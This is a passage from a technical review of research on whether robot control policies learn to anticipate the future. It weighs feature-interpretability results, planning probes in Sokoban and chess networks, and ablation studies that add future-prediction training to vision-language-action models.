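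|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | no | 67.4% | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| π0.5 | no | 64.1% | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| X-VLA | no | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | yes | 83.7% | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| FastWAM | yes | 25.2% | 70.8% | 4.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | yes | 76.0% | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| LingBot-VA | yes | 10.3% | 72.7% | 17.0% |

Fewer than 1% of the features in the action-producing parts of the three cloned policies counted as predictive, compared with 53.2% in LingBot-VA's stream of imagined images. π0.5 had no predictive features on the two-armed tasks of another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0.

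The sorting procedure made it likely that few features from cloned policies would be classed as predictive, whatever those policies represent, so these figures are weak evidence that cloning leaves almost no trace of the future in a policy. Mai and colleagues labeled about 45 features from each model by hand and trained a classifier on these labels to sort the rest. None of the 18 features they labeled as clearly predictive came from a cloned policy. They labeled 14 features from π0 and 13 from π0.5 as "uncertain" and left those out of the training data. The training data therefore contained no examples labeled as predictive from a cloned policy.

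Mai and colleagues classify each feature using seven statistics. Future consistency, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the network's later states, counts most toward the predictive class. For world-action models, they computed it on the stream that generates imagined futures. Cloned policies have no such stream, so they compared features of the present with later activations, and they advise against interpreting that score as imagination.

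Another statistic measures how well a feature predicts the robot's upcoming actions. This could be a reason to label a feature predictive by hand, but the fitted classifier counts it strongly toward "reactive" and slightly against "predictive". The classifier would therefore tend to label a feature reactive if a cloned policy uses it to anticipate the end of its own action chunk.

LingBot-VA has the largest share of predictive features in the table, but its average future consistency is the lowest of the seven policies, at −0.006, compared with 0.011 for π0.5. Its features differ mainly in how much of the time they are active. On average, a LingBot-VA feature was active in 93% of episodes and stayed on for 47% of an episode at a stretch, compared with 13% and 12% for π0.5. The classifier counts both wide coverage and long activity toward the predictive class, though a feature that stays on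 for half an episode need not forecast anything. Mai and colleagues also tested LingBot-VA on only 10 LIBERO tasks and the others on 40, and a feature tied to one task will appear in a larger share of episodes when there are fewer tasks.

Mai and colleagues describe the features of π0 and π0.5 as mainly reactive, but by their own figures about two thirds of the visual features are memorized. These large shares may be weak evidence for the lookup view, because a feature that represents a moka pot would be classified as memorized if moka pots appear in only a few tasks. Cosmos Policy has an even larger memorized share, yet it succeeds in 98% of episodes and disturbs other objects less than any other policy in the comparison.

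As a group, the world-action models moved the target object more steadily and disturbed other objects less. The exception is FastWAM, whose total disturbance of other objects was 0.673 on Mai and colleagues' scale, close to the 0.687 of π0.5, while VLA-JEPA scored 0.036. Mai and colleagues also tried to predict each episode's outcome from the statistics of its features. Leaving out the predictive features worsened some forecasts, such as whether the robot would place the object correctly, and improved others. They call their evidence associative because they did not alter any features while a policy was running.

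### Planning in networks that learned games

Experiments on game-playing networks have gone further. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone, without being given a model of the game or trained to predict what would happen next.

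Bush and colleagues used probes to decode, for each square of the maze, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these predictions traced a route, which the network extended and revised over successive rounds of computation. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow it. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to play better when given extra rounds of computation before moving.

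This is evidence that the agent uses the information the probes decode. The probes decode the agent's intended route, which alone would be close to an on-policy prediction, but the agent also built up possible routes and abandoned those that did not work, which requires some information about how pushes affect boxes.

Jenner and colleagues (2024) reported a similar finding in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They examined the network that proposes moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's usual search. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the activations on certain squares involved in those later moves was unusually damaging to the network's choice of the current move.

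How far these findings apply to robots depends on how the networks learned. The Sokoban agent learned directly from the consequences of its actions, since it tried bad pushes and lost reward for them. A behavior-cloned policy gets no such experience in training, so the Sokoban result mainly shows that a network can learn to plan without being explicitly trained to predict states.

The chess network is closer to a cloned policy. It learned to propose moves by predicting which ones a search program had favored in games the engine played against itself. This is a form of imitation in which the demonstrator looked ahead. It was not pure cloning, because the network also learned to predict who would win, and the search used the network and improved along with it. Still, this example makes it hard to argue that a network trained to match an expert's choices can never learn to look ahead.

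Predicting the consequences of its moves is unusually useful to a network that plays chess, because the right move often depends on an exact sequence of replies and there are far too many positions to store. A person reaching for a cup usually doesn't need such a calculation, and a robot that reaches slightly wrong can correct itself with the next image. Robot demonstrations would be more like chess if small differences in the scene led to different first movements because of what would happen several steps later. That might be true of stacking crockery, but not of picking up a can from a clear table.

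Molinari and colleagues modeled their probes on work with the game Othello, in which a transformer trained only to predict legal moves was found to represent the state of the board. That network received a list of moves and no picture, so it had to track the board's state to predict which moves were legal. Molinari and colleagues point out that representing the scene would be trivial for OpenVLA, because its cameras show it, so they looked for changes in the scene instead. The cameras also leave OpenVLA with less need to compute what its past actions did.

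### Adding prediction to the training

Two studies from October 2026 measured the effect of adding prediction training to behavior cloning while keeping most other things fixed. The effect should be small if cloning alone already gives policies all the foresight they can use.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, started from two world-action models, FastWAM and ImageWAM, and varied only the extra training target. In one condition the policies learned to generate future video or images, as their designers intended. In others they learned to predict how a frozen second network would encode a frame, either the current one or later ones. Yu and colleagues removed this prediction module after training, so the finished policies ran exactly as before. The success rates are for a sample of 1,506 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus:

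| Extra training target | FastWAM design | ImageWAM design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 61.4% |
| Generate the future video or image | 55.3% | 65.3% |
| Encoding of the current frame | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Encoding of future frames | 55.6% | 80.0% |

Comparing the last two rows helps show whether the gains could come from any additional visual training. Predicting the current frame's encoding improved the ImageWAM design by about 8 points but did not help the FastWAM design. In both designs, predicting the future frame's encoding gave results 10 or 11 points higher than predicting the current one. The encoder did not need to be trained. Future targets still gave 58.6% and 72.5% when a frozen network with random weights replaced it, presumably because that network's output varies with what is in the future frame.

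*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of adding prediction to a policy with a flow-matching head. The simplest adds only a training target. The most robust adds a separate "future expert", which continues to run alongside the action expert. This version raised success on the full LIBERO-Plus from 71.8% to 76.2%, and repeating the training with other random seeds gave a similar gain.

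They also tested what produced that gain. The future expert adds parameters and a second set of visual features, which alone raised success to 73.6%. Success was 74.0% when the expert was trained to predict the current frame's features and 76.2% when it was trained to predict future features. About half of the 4.4-point improvement therefore came from predicting future features instead of current ones.

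Cloning alone does seem to leave out something that training to predict the future supplies, but it is less clear that this is foresight. To predict how a scene will change, a network has to pick out the gripper and the objects that are about to move, and ignore the background. That would also improve how it represents the current scene. Comparing it with a network trained to predict the current frame cannot rule out this explanation, because predicting the current frame gives no special weight to the things that move.

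The pattern of gains offers some support for this reading. Ma and colleagues' future expert helped most when they moved the camera (11.5 points) or added image noise (7 points), neither of which changes the correct action. It helped by only 2.1 points when the arm started in a new pose, which requires different movements. Yu and colleagues' results are less consistent. When they replaced image generation with future encodings in the ImageWAM design, success with new cameras rose from 57.9% to 83.8%, but success with new starting poses fell. When they replaced video generation with future encodings in the FastWAM design, success with new cameras barely changed, while success with new starting poses rose from 50.3% to 68.0%.

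Other results look more like foresight. In Ma and colleagues' tests on RoboTwin 2.0 under the training conditions, prediction added 5.5 to 8.6 points on short tasks and 16.5 to 26.3 on long ones. On a benchmark where the target moves across the table, success rose from 10.6% to as much as 15.5%. However, the target moves whether or not the robot acts, so a policy could anticipate that motion without predicting what the robot's own push will do.

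Neither study gave its policies a forward model. In both, the predictor works from the current image and usually the instruction, with no candidate action as input. Ma and colleagues deliberately kept the future expert from reading the action expert's tokens, and describe their subject as anticipating the future along demonstrated trajectories. Both studies trained their policies in on-policy prediction. Yu and colleagues found signs that the coming change was easier to decode from the policy trained on future frames, as such training should produce.

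Predicting futures doesn't change the ideal policy, so the gains must come from how networks learn from limited data or how they behave in scenes unlike the recordings. If the gains came only from a shortage of demonstrations, they should shrink as the data grow. On LIBERO-Plus, the future expert led by 4.9 points with a quarter of the demonstrations, 7 with half and 4.4 with all of them, which shows no clear trend over that range.

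Ma and colleagues' designs would also allow a direct test of whether a policy uses its predictions. One of them gives the action expert a finished prediction of the future scene as an input. While the robot runs, an experimenter could replace that prediction with the features of a scene in which the cup has fallen. If the arm then moved differently, the prediction would be affecting the action. The prediction would still be on-policy, unless someone also changed the predictor to take a candidate push as input.

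The results were weaker for π0.5, which was pretrained on a large body of robot data. Two of the four methods raised its success rate on RoboTwin 2.0, from 69.1% to 71.3% and 71.7%. One made almost no difference, and the simplest lowered it to 63.6%. Perhaps π0.5 had already learned much of what training it to predict would add. Ma and colleagues suggest that the simplest method failed for a different reason, because the new target distorted visual features the policy relied on. Success stayed below the baseline at every strength of the target they tried. They caution against attributing the difference between π0.5 and their other policy to robot pretraining alone, since the two also differ in size, vision encoder and action head.
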